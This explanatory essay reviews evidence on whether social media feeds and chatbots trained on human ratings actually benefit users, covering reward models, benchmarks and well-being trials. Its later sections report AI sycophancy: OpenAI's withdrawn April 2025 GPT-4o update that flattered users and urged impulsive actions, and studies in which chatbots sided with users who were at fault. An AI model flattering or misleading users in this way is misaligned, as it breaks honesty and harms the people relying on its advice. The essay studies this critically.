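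These effects are small, equivalent on average to about 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Instagram result could be due to chance once the other outcomes are taken into account. It was larger for women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

The bottom row of the table shows that people who left Instagram spent the time on other apps. The result therefore mostly compares Instagram with apps such as TikTok and YouTube, and reveals little about how these people would feel if they spent less time on their phones. Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the study. It also excluded anyone who wanted more than $25 a week, and those people may be the ones who benefit most from the platforms.

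A randomised trial was still worthwhile because other methods gave unreliable estimates. When Allcott and colleagues used the same data to compare heavier and lighter users, or to follow the same people over time, the estimates erred in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

The study did not ask about life satisfaction, but suppose that leaving Facebook raised it by 0.06 standard deviations too, or about 0.14 points. A benefit function based on WELLBYs would then value the extra five weeks away at 0.14 × 5/52 ≈ 0.0135 WELLBYs, or about £175 at the UK Treasury's price, while one based on willingness to accept money would count them as a loss. This rough calculation is only an illustration, but it suggests that an effect this small on mood could still matter next to the payments.

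### Paying for everyone to leave

In these experiments, each person left while nearly all their friends stayed. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) also asked what people would pay for everyone to leave together. More than 1,000 US college students stated their price for four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The researchers would later draw a price at random and make the offer only to students whose answers implied they would accept it, so a student who exaggerated could miss out on a deal she wanted.

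| Who leaves | TikTok | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the student | needs to receive $55 | needs to receive $47 |
| The student, when other participants are also asked to leave | needs to receive $39 | needs to receive $37 |
| All participants on campus (current users' answers) | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| All participants on campus (answers of users and non-users) | would pay $43 | would pay $9 |

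The top row and the bottom two rows can all be true of a person with consistent preferences. If we value a campus without TikTok at $0, and the average user would pay $24 for it, then using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24 to her. She would need $55 to leave by herself, so being left out is worth −$24 − $55 = −$79. She uses TikTok because being left out is worse, but an economist who saw only the $55 would conclude that TikTok benefits her.

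Users disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. About 60% of TikTok users would pay to have the app removed from campus for the four weeks, compared with 46% of Instagram users for theirs. When asked directly, 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without it. The two TikTok questions differ, since a student might welcome a month's break for everyone without wanting the app to disappear for good, but the gap is still a reason not to treat the dollar amounts as exact. College students may also feel more pressure to keep up with their peers than other adults do. As a check, the researchers asked about a maps app as well, and only 5% preferred a world without it.

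### Why people want payment to feel better

Habit is one explanation for the conflict between payments and mood. People may open an app many times a day without deciding to, in which case the time they spend on it is weak evidence of its value. The lower use of Facebook after the 2018 experiment fits this explanation. But people name a price deliberately, so habit can explain the prices they named only if they expect to crave the app when it is gone. They would then be a little like Parfit's addict, who wants a drug every morning but gets no pleasure from it.

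People may also misjudge how much they would miss the platform. The price they asked to stay off Facebook fell after four weeks away, which suggests that some had overestimated how much they would miss it. Most still wanted to be paid, though, even though they now knew what a month without Facebook was like.

Social pressure has the most direct evidence. Bursztyn and colleagues report that, among users who wanted the platform gone but stayed on it, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. This is hard to reconcile with the deactivation experiments, in which people who left alone felt slightly better on average. If being left out is so unpleasant, they should have felt worse. The students may have overestimated how bad it would be, or the main harm of being left out may be missing invitations and news rather than feeling worse.

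Social media may also give people benefits that questions about mood don't measure. The people who left Facebook in 2018 knew less about the news, and some may have lost touch with relatives abroad. Users could reasonably accept a slightly worse mood to stay informed or in contact, just as students in Benjamin and colleagues' surveys gave up some happiness for other things.

These explanations are compatible, and the experiments cannot show how much each contributes. A trial in which whole groups of friends left together would help test this, because it would remove most of the pressure but leave the other three explanations in place.

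### Ranking by what people say they want

A company could ask users what they want to see instead of relying on their behaviour. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect, Trustworthiness* (2024) notes that YouTube has long used viewer surveys for this. Few users answer surveys, so a company has to train a model to predict what the others would have said, then give the prediction a weight in the ranking score. Chatbot developers use people's ratings in a similar way.

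Facebook's experience suggests that the difficult part is deciding how much weight to give users' judgements. In 2020, Kevin Roose, Mike Isaac and Sheera Frenkel reported in the *New York Times* that the company had asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to consider a post bad if it had reached many people. Facebook trained a model to recognise posts that users would consider bad and moved them down the feed. People then saw fewer of these posts but also opened Facebook less often, so the company chose a weaker version that avoided that drop.

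Milli and colleagues simulated a feed by taking the roughly 20 tweets that each participant had rated and keeping the ten that the participant most wanted to see. Its tweets expressed less anger and made people happier than those in Twitter's own feed. The simulated feed also contained less political hostility, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side hardly changed.

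The simulation had few tweets to choose from, and Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of them, so a real feed could include more civil posts from opponents. But even perfectly reported preferences would still be an incomplete measure of benefit, because a person's wish to read attacks on her opponents doesn't reflect how those attacks affect the opponents. A benefit function should count everyone affected.

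### A trial of five other rankings

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to test alternative rankings on people's real Facebook, X and Reddit feeds for up to six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 users to the normal feeds or to one of five new rankings, three of which came from a competition among researchers. Two of the five moved respectful and well-reasoned posts up the feed, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. The other three each added or substituted one kind of post, either news from reliable sources, posts likely to appeal to both Democrats and Republicans, or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

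The researchers measured well-being with five standard questions, including one about how often people had felt calm and relaxed. The table gives the average effect of the five rankings.

| Outcome | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Well-being | −0.003 standard deviations |
| Dislike of the other party relative to one's own | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Quality of experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |
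| Daily time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes |
| Daily time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes |
| Daily time on X | +0.32 minutes |

All the effects were statistically significant except the one on well-being. The uncertainty range for that effect is roughly −0.04 to +0.03, so the rankings probably did not improve well-being as much as leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state. No single ranking had a detectable effect on well-being either.

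This is a fairly weak test of how much ranking affects well-being, because the extension worked only on computers and most people use social media on their phones. It recorded an average of eight or nine minutes a day on the three platforms combined, whereas people who left Facebook gave up 37 minutes a day. Only 3,739 participants answered the final survey, although dropout was similar across the groups.

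The fall in the quality of people's experiences suggests that changes meant to help users can make their feeds worse. The measure was based on whether people said they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a bad experience or seen something bad for the world. It fell most with the added news (−0.068) and the posts that challenged stereotypes (−0.064). Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news is upsetting, that people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and that the new posts may have displaced ones they valued. The ranking that promoted respectful posts and demoted insults reduced partisan dislike by 0.042 standard deviations with no clear loss in people's experiences, and people spent more time on X.

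Four of the five rankings were designed to reduce polarisation and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news, so the trial shows only that well-being did not improve as a side effect. To rank for well-being, a company would need to know which posts improve it, and neither clicks nor surveys about individual posts measure that. The company could find out by randomly varying users' feeds and asking about their well-being weeks later, but with effects this small it would need a very large number of users.

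## Chatbot reward models trained on human ratings

Chatbot developers, like social media companies, train models to predict how people will judge what they read. A feed can only choose among posts people have already written, but a chatbot can learn to write whatever the model predicts people will judge favorably. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the developer fits a reward model to people's choices between pairs of replies and then trains the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores more highly.

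### From choices to scores

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether she should leave her job and open a café. A rater reads two possible replies, A and B, and picks the better one. Most reward models link such choices to scores through the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the replies have scores *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ, the probability that a rater prefers A is

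*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)).

The probability is the logistic function of the difference in scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when the difference is 1, and about 88% when the difference is 2.

The reward model is usually a language model altered to output a number instead of text. Training adjusts its weights to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the penalty for each comparison as ln(1 + e^(*r*₋ − *r*₊)), where *r*₊ is the score of the reply the rater chose and *r*₋ that of the other reply. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen reply scores 1 point higher and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower.

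These formulas use only differences in score, so adding 10 to every score wouldn't change how well they fit the raters' choices. Raters also compare replies to the same question, so a developer could add a different number to the scores for each question without changing the fit. The comparisons therefore can't show whether a good reply to someone in despair is worth more than a good reply about a recipe. Because the scores have no zero point, as health values do at death, the comparisons also can't show whether even the best reply does the user any good.

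The size of a difference in scores is also hard to interpret, because it reflects how often raters agree, not how much is at stake. If nearly everyone spots a spelling mistake, the two replies will get very different scores. If one reply recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine and few raters notice, the scores will be close. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the replies are about equally good from those hard because the difference is hidden. The Bradley–Terry model treats both as small differences in value.

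### How pooling raters becomes a vote

Raters often disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of only about 63% between raters on a widely used set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. When a developer pools everyone's choices to fit one set of scores, the fitting procedure resolves these disagreements without anyone choosing a rule for doing so.

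Wang and colleagues cite a proof by Siththaranjan and others that Bradley–Terry training on comparisons pooled across raters implicitly applies the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. Suppose raters compare three replies to the woman who wants to open a café. Sixty percent rank the encouraging reply first, the balanced one second and the discouraging one last. The other 40% rank the balanced reply first, the discouraging one second and the encouraging one last. The table shows the result if raters compare every pair equally often.

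| Reply | Share of raters who prefer it to each of the other two | Total | Fitted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encouraging | 60% and 60% | 1.2 | 0 |
| Balanced | 40% and 100% | 1.4 | 0.30 |
| Discouraging | 40% and 0% | 0.4 | −1.24 |

The balanced reply gets the highest score, although only 40% of raters prefer it to the encouraging one. The fitted scores imply that 58% do. Scoring the balanced reply highest may be a sensible compromise, but the encouraging reply would have scored highest if raters had compared only those two, without the discouraging reply.

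The rule also ignores how much each reply helps or harms people. Encouragement might please most users slightly and cost a few of them their savings. Calculating the total benefit would require knowing the size of each effect, which a choice between two replies doesn't show.

Wang and colleagues built a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each reply instead of one number. Its predictions split into more distinct peaks when human raters disagreed more, so it preserves information that ordinary reward models lose. Somebody still has to decide how to turn the spread into a single score for training. Wang and colleagues used the average in their main tests.

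### Agreement with raters and with correct answers

The most direct way to check a reward model is to test whether it predicts comparisons it wasn't trained on. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing a reply, on two sets of human preferences. The 20 included general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models matched people's choices in 72.5% to 79.9% of cases on HelpSteer3 and 60.4% to 69.8% on PPE-Preference, compared with 50% for guessing.

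These figures are better than they look. If two raters agree 63% of the time, even a model that always picked the more popular reply would match a randomly chosen rater at most about 75% of the time. Agreement varies between data sets, so 75% is only a rough estimate of the highest possible score. A lower score also may not mean that a model is a worse judge. On PPE-Preference, Gemini 3 Pro matched people's choices 62.7% of the time, compared with 69.8% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model may have worse judgement, or it may detect faults that the raters missed.

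Benchmarks avoid this ambiguity by using replies that are clearly right or wrong. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 questions, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. In five of its six categories, the reward model must score the one correct reply above three bad ones, so guessing would score 25%. The table shows what counts as correct and how the highest-ranked model in the original paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, performed.

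| Category | What makes a reply correct | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factuality | Two language models agree that it is accurate | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | A program confirms that it follows a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
| Maths | It has the right answer, which the researchers checked by hand | 77.6 |
| Safety | It helps or refuses as a written standard requires | 96.7 |
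| Focus | It answers the question that the user asked | 98.4 |
| Ties | It is one of several equally good answers, such as "red" for a colour of the rainbow | 81.2 |

The average is 84.1. A year later, *Skill-RM* (2026) still included this model among its strongest baselines, with scores of 92.8 on RM-Bench, which tests whether style distracts a reward model from content, and 80.0 on JudgeBench. A version trained on 40 million comparisons reached 96.0 on RM-Bench, according to a table in *Patterning in Practice* (2026). Scores for precise instructions, which were low, are also improving. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports 81.9 for a judge that works from explicit criteria, though it did much worse than Skywork on safety.

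Reward models have therefore become good at recognising correct answers, which is useful because wrong answers rarely help anyone. But no category in the table measures whether a reply benefits the user, or even whether the user likes it. Malik and colleagues chose to measure correctness because preferences are subjective. *UXBench Pro* (2026) objects that such benchmarks don't test whether a reward model captures the experience of different users.

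### Whether an accurate judge trains a better chatbot

Developers want accurate reward models so that they can build better chatbots. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) describes a "proxy gap" between a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark and the quality of the chatbot it produces. The size of the gap depends on how the developer uses the reward model.

Developers can use a reward model without changing the chatbot. The chatbot writes several replies to each question, and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 replies per question. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the chatbot's results on tests of maths, coding, general knowledge and other skills.

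RewardBench 2 is much less informative about reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot itself. Malik and colleagues trained chatbots with 17 reward models and found that low scores on the benchmark roughly identified the weakest ones. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good chatbots. Some high-scoring reward models did not help, especially those built from a different language model than the chatbot. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training.

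Lai and colleagues offer an explanation. They trained two copies of the same small chatbot, each with a different generative reward model. The reward models were almost equally accurate (74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3), and the reward rose steadily in both cases, but one chatbot improved on independent tests and the other collapsed. The reward models differed in how often they picked the right reply for a bad reason. In an example from the paper, a user says that she froze during a presentation. The reward model correctly prefers a kind reply to a clinical one, but cites the kind reply's bullet points as the reason. A chatbot trained with this reward model might learn to write more lists instead of being kinder.

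The judge whose chatbot collapsed gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices on HelpSteer3, compared with 40% for the other judge. Across all the judges that Lai and colleagues used to train chatbots, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the chatbot's later performance. When they counted only correct choices with sound reasons, the correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. This is promising, but they tested only a few judges and had trained some of them to give sound reasons. Gemini 3 Pro also both wrote the reference reasons and graded the judges against them.

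### What a rater cannot see

All these checks assess only the reply. A rater can tell within a minute that one answer to the nervous presenter is kinder, but not whether the presenter felt better that evening, practised for the next talk or decided never to speak in public again. Raters are often paid to judge replies to other people's questions, so they are in a similar position to healthy people who value an illness in an interview.

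Even reward models for counselling have this limitation. *PRMB* (2026) introduces a benchmark for long counselling conversations and checks whether reward models that score higher on it select better replies. The correlation is 0.70, slightly higher than the 0.63 for RewardBench 2. But replies are judged by how closely they resemble what a reference counsellor wrote. This shows whether the chatbot sounds like a counsellor, which may matter, but not whether clients recover. Trials that follow users over time could measure recovery.

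### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A user's own rating should be better evidence than a stranger's, and OpenAI collects many such ratings through ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In April 2025, it used them to train an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, but withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model had begun to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions.

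OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

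Giving more weight to the signal from users can make a flattering reply score higher than an honest one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal gives the honest reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while the signal from users gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the users' signal is added to the main one with a weight of 0.2, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.90 to 0.78. If the weight is 0.8, the flattering reply scores higher, at 1.32 to 1.20.

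Before the release, the results of OpenAI's offline tests of personality and of skills such as maths and coding generally looked good. The small number of users given the model also seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were not looking specifically for sycophancy, and none of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured it. OpenAI decided not to delay the update because of a few people's impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

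The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

The user trial was weak evidence because OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. The company had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so a good result mostly confirmed that the training had worked. The testers' impressions were vaguer but more independent of what OpenAI had optimised. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the weights or the test results, so outsiders can't tell how much the users' ratings contributed.

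In its second account, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try models earlier and announce even subtle changes. These precautions are sensible, but nobody has validated the testers' judgement as a measure of benefit either.

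In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That change would help with advice that people come to regret, but not with a case where a chatbot persuaded someone that a quarrel was entirely her sister's fault, if she remained grateful for the support.

### Telling wants from mistakes

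A user who gives a flattering reply a thumbs-up may want flattery, or she may want an honest opinion and have mistaken the flattery for one. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that no amount of behaviour, and so no number of ratings, can show which she wants without further assumptions.

The argument divides any explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which describes what a person wants, and a planner, which describes how she acts on those wants, including her mistakes. Behaviour reveals only what the two produce together, so at least three explanations perfectly fit whatever she does. She may be completely rational and want to do exactly what she does, she may want the opposite and get every decision wrong, or she may want nothing and act from habit. Further observation can't rule any of these out, because each fits everything she could ever do.

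When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this doesn't help here. Any correct explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Each of the three absurd explanations is that description plus a line or two, such as "and she wants to do all of this", so each is about as simple as an explanation can be. The true account, which has to separate her wants from her biases, is probably longer.

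Xing proves a narrower result for the comparisons that train reward models. In his model,

observed difference = lean + attention × true difference,

where the lean is a tendency to pick one reply regardless of its merits, perhaps because it is longer. Suppose 55% of raters prefer reply A, which corresponds to an observed difference of 0.2. Perhaps A really is better by 0.2 and raters pay full attention. Perhaps A is better by 2, but they pay a tenth as much attention to what makes it better. Or B is better by 1, and a lean of 1.2 towards A hides this. The choices fit all three.

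The standard answer is that modest assumptions about error are enough to infer what people want from their choices. Nobody seriously believes that people get every decision wrong, and we understand our friends well enough by assuming that they usually pursue what they want and make familiar kinds of mistakes. In Xing's model, Bradley–Terry scores rank replies correctly if raters are unbiased and pay the same attention to every comparison.

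That last assumption is a strong one for chatbots, since a rater can notice a friendly tone at once but may need ten minutes to find a false claim. Xing also examined votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models, and found cycles too large to be explained by chance. In a cycle, model A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, but C does better against A than any single set of scores allows. Uneven attention could cause this, but so could pooling votes from people with different tastes.

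The reply does refute the claim that learning what people want is hopeless. Researchers can also test some assumptions about error, for example by giving raters a fact-check of both chatbot replies and seeing who changes their mind. Those who switch were probably mistaken about the facts, while those who still prefer the flattering reply may really want it. But some assumptions are partly about values. No fact-check could show whether the Cornell students who preferred a practical career to a happier one were making a mistake.

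### Whether preferences are the right target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi‑Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences would be the wrong basis for AI even if people's ratings contained no mistakes. The paper objects to what it calls the "preferentist" approach, which represents people's values as preferences, treats rationality as satisfying preferences as fully as possible, and tries to make AI systems satisfy the preferences of one person or of many people combined.

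One objection to using preferences to represent people's values is that they leave out what those values mean. A rater may reject a reply because it is cruel, dishonest or dull, but the reward model receives the same record in each case. Another objection is that some values may not be comparable on a single scale, so no score could correctly represent how much kindness makes up for a given amount of dishonesty. A third is that rational choice theory explains how to pursue preferences consistently but not which preferences are acceptable.

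Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate these standards. People already hold many human roles to such standards. A good teacher doesn't give pupils whatever marks they would like, and a good doctor doesn't prescribe antibiotics for a cold because the patient asks. On this view, the April update was faulty because an assistant shouldn't flatter people, however much they enjoy it. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the company wrote it rather than negotiating it with everyone affected.

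Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, raises the familiar concern that preferences may be misinformed or adapted to bad circumstances. Li also warns that relying on negotiation instead could give less say to groups that lack the means to organise and take part.

The best defence of preferences is that they respect people's authority to decide what is good for them. A chatbot trained to promote what experts consider a good life may steer millions of people towards values they don't share. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI to support human flourishing but take this danger seriously. They would let users choose what a system optimises for. Some might choose a chatbot that simply follows instructions, and others one that holds them to their long-term goals.

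This defence is convincing for choices that people make deliberately. A writer who tells a chatbot to criticise her drafts harshly has decided what she wants, and the chatbot should respect that even if she dislikes reading the criticism. But a user who gives a thumbs-up after a compliment has not decided that compliments matter more than the truth. A reward model trained on pooled ratings also gives each user what other people preferred, which doesn't give her authority over her own good. Respect for users' authority is therefore a much stronger argument for letting them set their own chatbot's goals than for ordinary RLHF.

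## Trials that measure chatbot users' well-being

To find out whether a chatbot benefits people, researchers need to ask users how they are days or weeks after using it, no matter who sets the chatbot's goals. Several research teams have done this in randomised trials with hundreds or thousands of users. The results are harder to interpret than ratings, but they come much closer to measuring benefit.

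### Experts' forecasts of long-term benefit

Studies of chatbot advice often collect only ratings of the advice. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) used 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, it compared two popular human replies, including the most upvoted one, with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The 161 raters had jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, counselling and fitness coaching, and did not know who or what had written each reply.

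The raters preferred the chatbots' advice even to the top Reddit comments. The chatbots' lead grew when the raters imagined the person following each reply for several months and ranked the replies by lasting benefit. GPT-4o also scored higher than the newer GPT-5 on almost every quality, although the raters found it slightly more eager to please.

Length may explain some of this, since longer replies can seem more thorough. In a subset of 25 posts, GPT-4o's replies averaged 191 words and the top Reddit comments averaged 113. The more basic limitation is that the ranking by lasting benefit was a forecast about strangers, and nobody asked the posters what they did next or how it turned out.

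### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

The UK government's AI Security Institute followed people who had asked GPT-4o for advice about their own problems (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). In July 2025, the researchers recruited 2,302 adults who were broadly representative of the UK population and randomly assigned them to nine groups. Each person talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group of about 250 people talked about a hobby or interest.

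The researchers prompted the model differently for each of the eight advice groups. Some prompts emphasised safety, some asked for concrete actions, and some included the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. A separate model screened every reply, and GPT-4o rewrote any that looked harmful. Without this filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply.

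Two to three weeks later, about 95% of the participants returned. In the advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies, who had also received suggestions from the chatbot. Within the advice groups, giving the model personal details raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones.

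These figures show that chatbots can influence what people do, or at least what they say they do. The researchers had no independent record of behaviour, and some participants may have said yes because they thought it was the expected answer.

### One score from ten questionnaires

Participants filled in ten questionnaires before the conversation, straight after it and at the follow-up. These covered depression, anxiety, physical symptoms, sleep, social life, feelings about work, current mood and general well-being. The researchers combined the answers into one score using factor analysis. This method assumes that each person has a level of general well-being, *F*, which nobody can observe directly but which affects all of their answers:

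answer to question *j* = *a*ⱼ × *F* + everything else that affects the answer.

If the answers and *F* are in standard units, the loading *a*ⱼ is the correlation between question *j* and *F*. If feeling cheerful has a loading of 0.8 and feeling physical pain has one of −0.4, the two answers should correlate at 0.8 × −0.4 = −0.32. A computer finds the loadings that best reproduce the actual correlations between all the questions, and uses them to estimate each person's *F*. Luettgau and colleagues calculated the loadings from the answers given before the conversation and used the same loadings afterwards, so that changes in the score would reflect changes in the answers.

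The score is itself a learned benefit function, but its weights reflect how strongly the answers correlate, not how much people care about what each question measures. It explained 27.3% of the variation in answers to 90 questions, so a typical loading was about √0.273 ≈ 0.52. If only a participant's physical symptoms improved, her score would barely change, even if those symptoms bothered her most. Benjamin and colleagues' trade-off survey would have given more weight to whatever people said they would sacrifice other things for.

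The score was also very stable, with correlations of at least 0.89 between the three measurements. This makes it reliable, but much of the score reflects lasting differences between people, which a 20-minute conversation is unlikely to change.

### What happened to well-being

The table gives differences in how much well-being changed from its starting level, with 95% intervals. Such scores are usually scaled so that one unit is about one standard deviation.

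| Comparison | Straight after | Two to three weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal advice against hobbies | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Advice with personal details against hobbies | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |
| Followed the advice or did not, advice groups | +0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | +0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
| Followed the advice or did not, hobby group | +0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | +0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

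People who had talked about a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than people who had talked about a hobby, which is unsurprising because hobbies are a more cheerful subject. By the follow-up, the difference had almost disappeared, and the interval is consistent with personal advice being better than a chat about hobbies by at most about 0.04 standard deviations.

The bottom two rows do not show that the advice worked for those who took it, because the researchers did not randomise who followed it. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. The pattern was at least as strong in the hobby group, where the advice had nothing to do with a personal problem, which makes this explanation more likely.

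The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether talking to GPT-4o is better than not talking to it. If both kinds of conversation had helped or harmed people equally, the difference between the groups would still have been close to zero. In each group, about 6–8% of participants moved into the range that suggests clinical depression or anxiety, or had clearly worse symptoms, but nobody knows what that rate would have been without any conversation.

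These results are consistent with the experts' favorable view of GPT-4o's advice. The advice may be better than Reddit's and still make no difference to how people feel three weeks later, particularly as most participants brought fairly minor problems and had only one conversation. Some benefits may also take longer to appear, since a person who starts looking for a better job in July may not be any happier by August.

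### Flattering advice

The withdrawn GPT-4o update suggests that training on users' ratings can make a chatbot more flattering. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on how flattery affects people, with 2,405 participants in the United States.

They first tested 11 chatbots on questions about personal behaviour and found that the chatbots endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they are in the wrong. When the forum's users had agreed that the person was in the wrong, the chatbots still sided with that person 51% of the time.

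In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had modified one version of the chatbot to endorse users about as often as leading commercial chatbots do, and another to disapprove. The table shows how much the flattering version changed people's answers compared with the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

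| Outcome | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People rated the flattering replies more highly, trusted them more and were more willing to come back, but they became less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

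People also seem bad at noticing flattery. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants considered the flattering and critical chatbots equally objective. In the second experiment, participants who were told that a human had written the reply rated it more highly than those who thought it came from an AI, but flattery affected both groups' judgement of the conflict by about the same amount. A low rating therefore doesn't mean that a reply has had little influence.

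This is the clearest evidence so far that users' ratings can favour replies with worse effects. However, the experiments compared flattery with disapproval and had no neutral reply, so some of the difference may come from critical replies making people doubt themselves. Also, nobody knows who was at fault in the conflicts people recalled from their own lives, so someone who had stood up to a bullying brother, for example, might have been right to feel more confident.

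Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions straight after the conversation. They did not check whether people later apologised, or whether either person was happier as a result. The user might even lose some pride by apologising while the other person gets most of the benefit, which a rating from the user alone would not measure.

### A month of daily conversations

Measuring the effects of daily chatbot use takes more than one conversation. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 981 people were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and talked about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. MIT and OpenAI collaborated on the research, and four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI.

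On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month but spent slightly less time socialising. Again, everyone used a chatbot, so the time of year may have caused these changes. The people who used ChatGPT most ended the month lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. This finding is worrying but correlational. For example, a participant whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more because of the breakup.

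The comparison between voice and text looks more reliable, because the researchers assigned these at random. Among people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, those with a voice version were a little less lonely and less dependent than those with text. But the version also affected how long people used ChatGPT. Average use was 4.35 minutes a day for text, 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the expressive voice. Six minutes a day is therefore typical for the expressive voice, but a text user who spends that long is unusually keen. Comparing people with equal usage partly undoes the randomisation, and the difference in loneliness may partly come from differences between the people in each group.

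Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot's personality more precisely. They found a pattern in the internal activity of a Llama model that made it seek a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings and talking about its supposed experiences. They created five versions of the model by varying how much of this pattern they added or subtracted, with subtraction making the model colder. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

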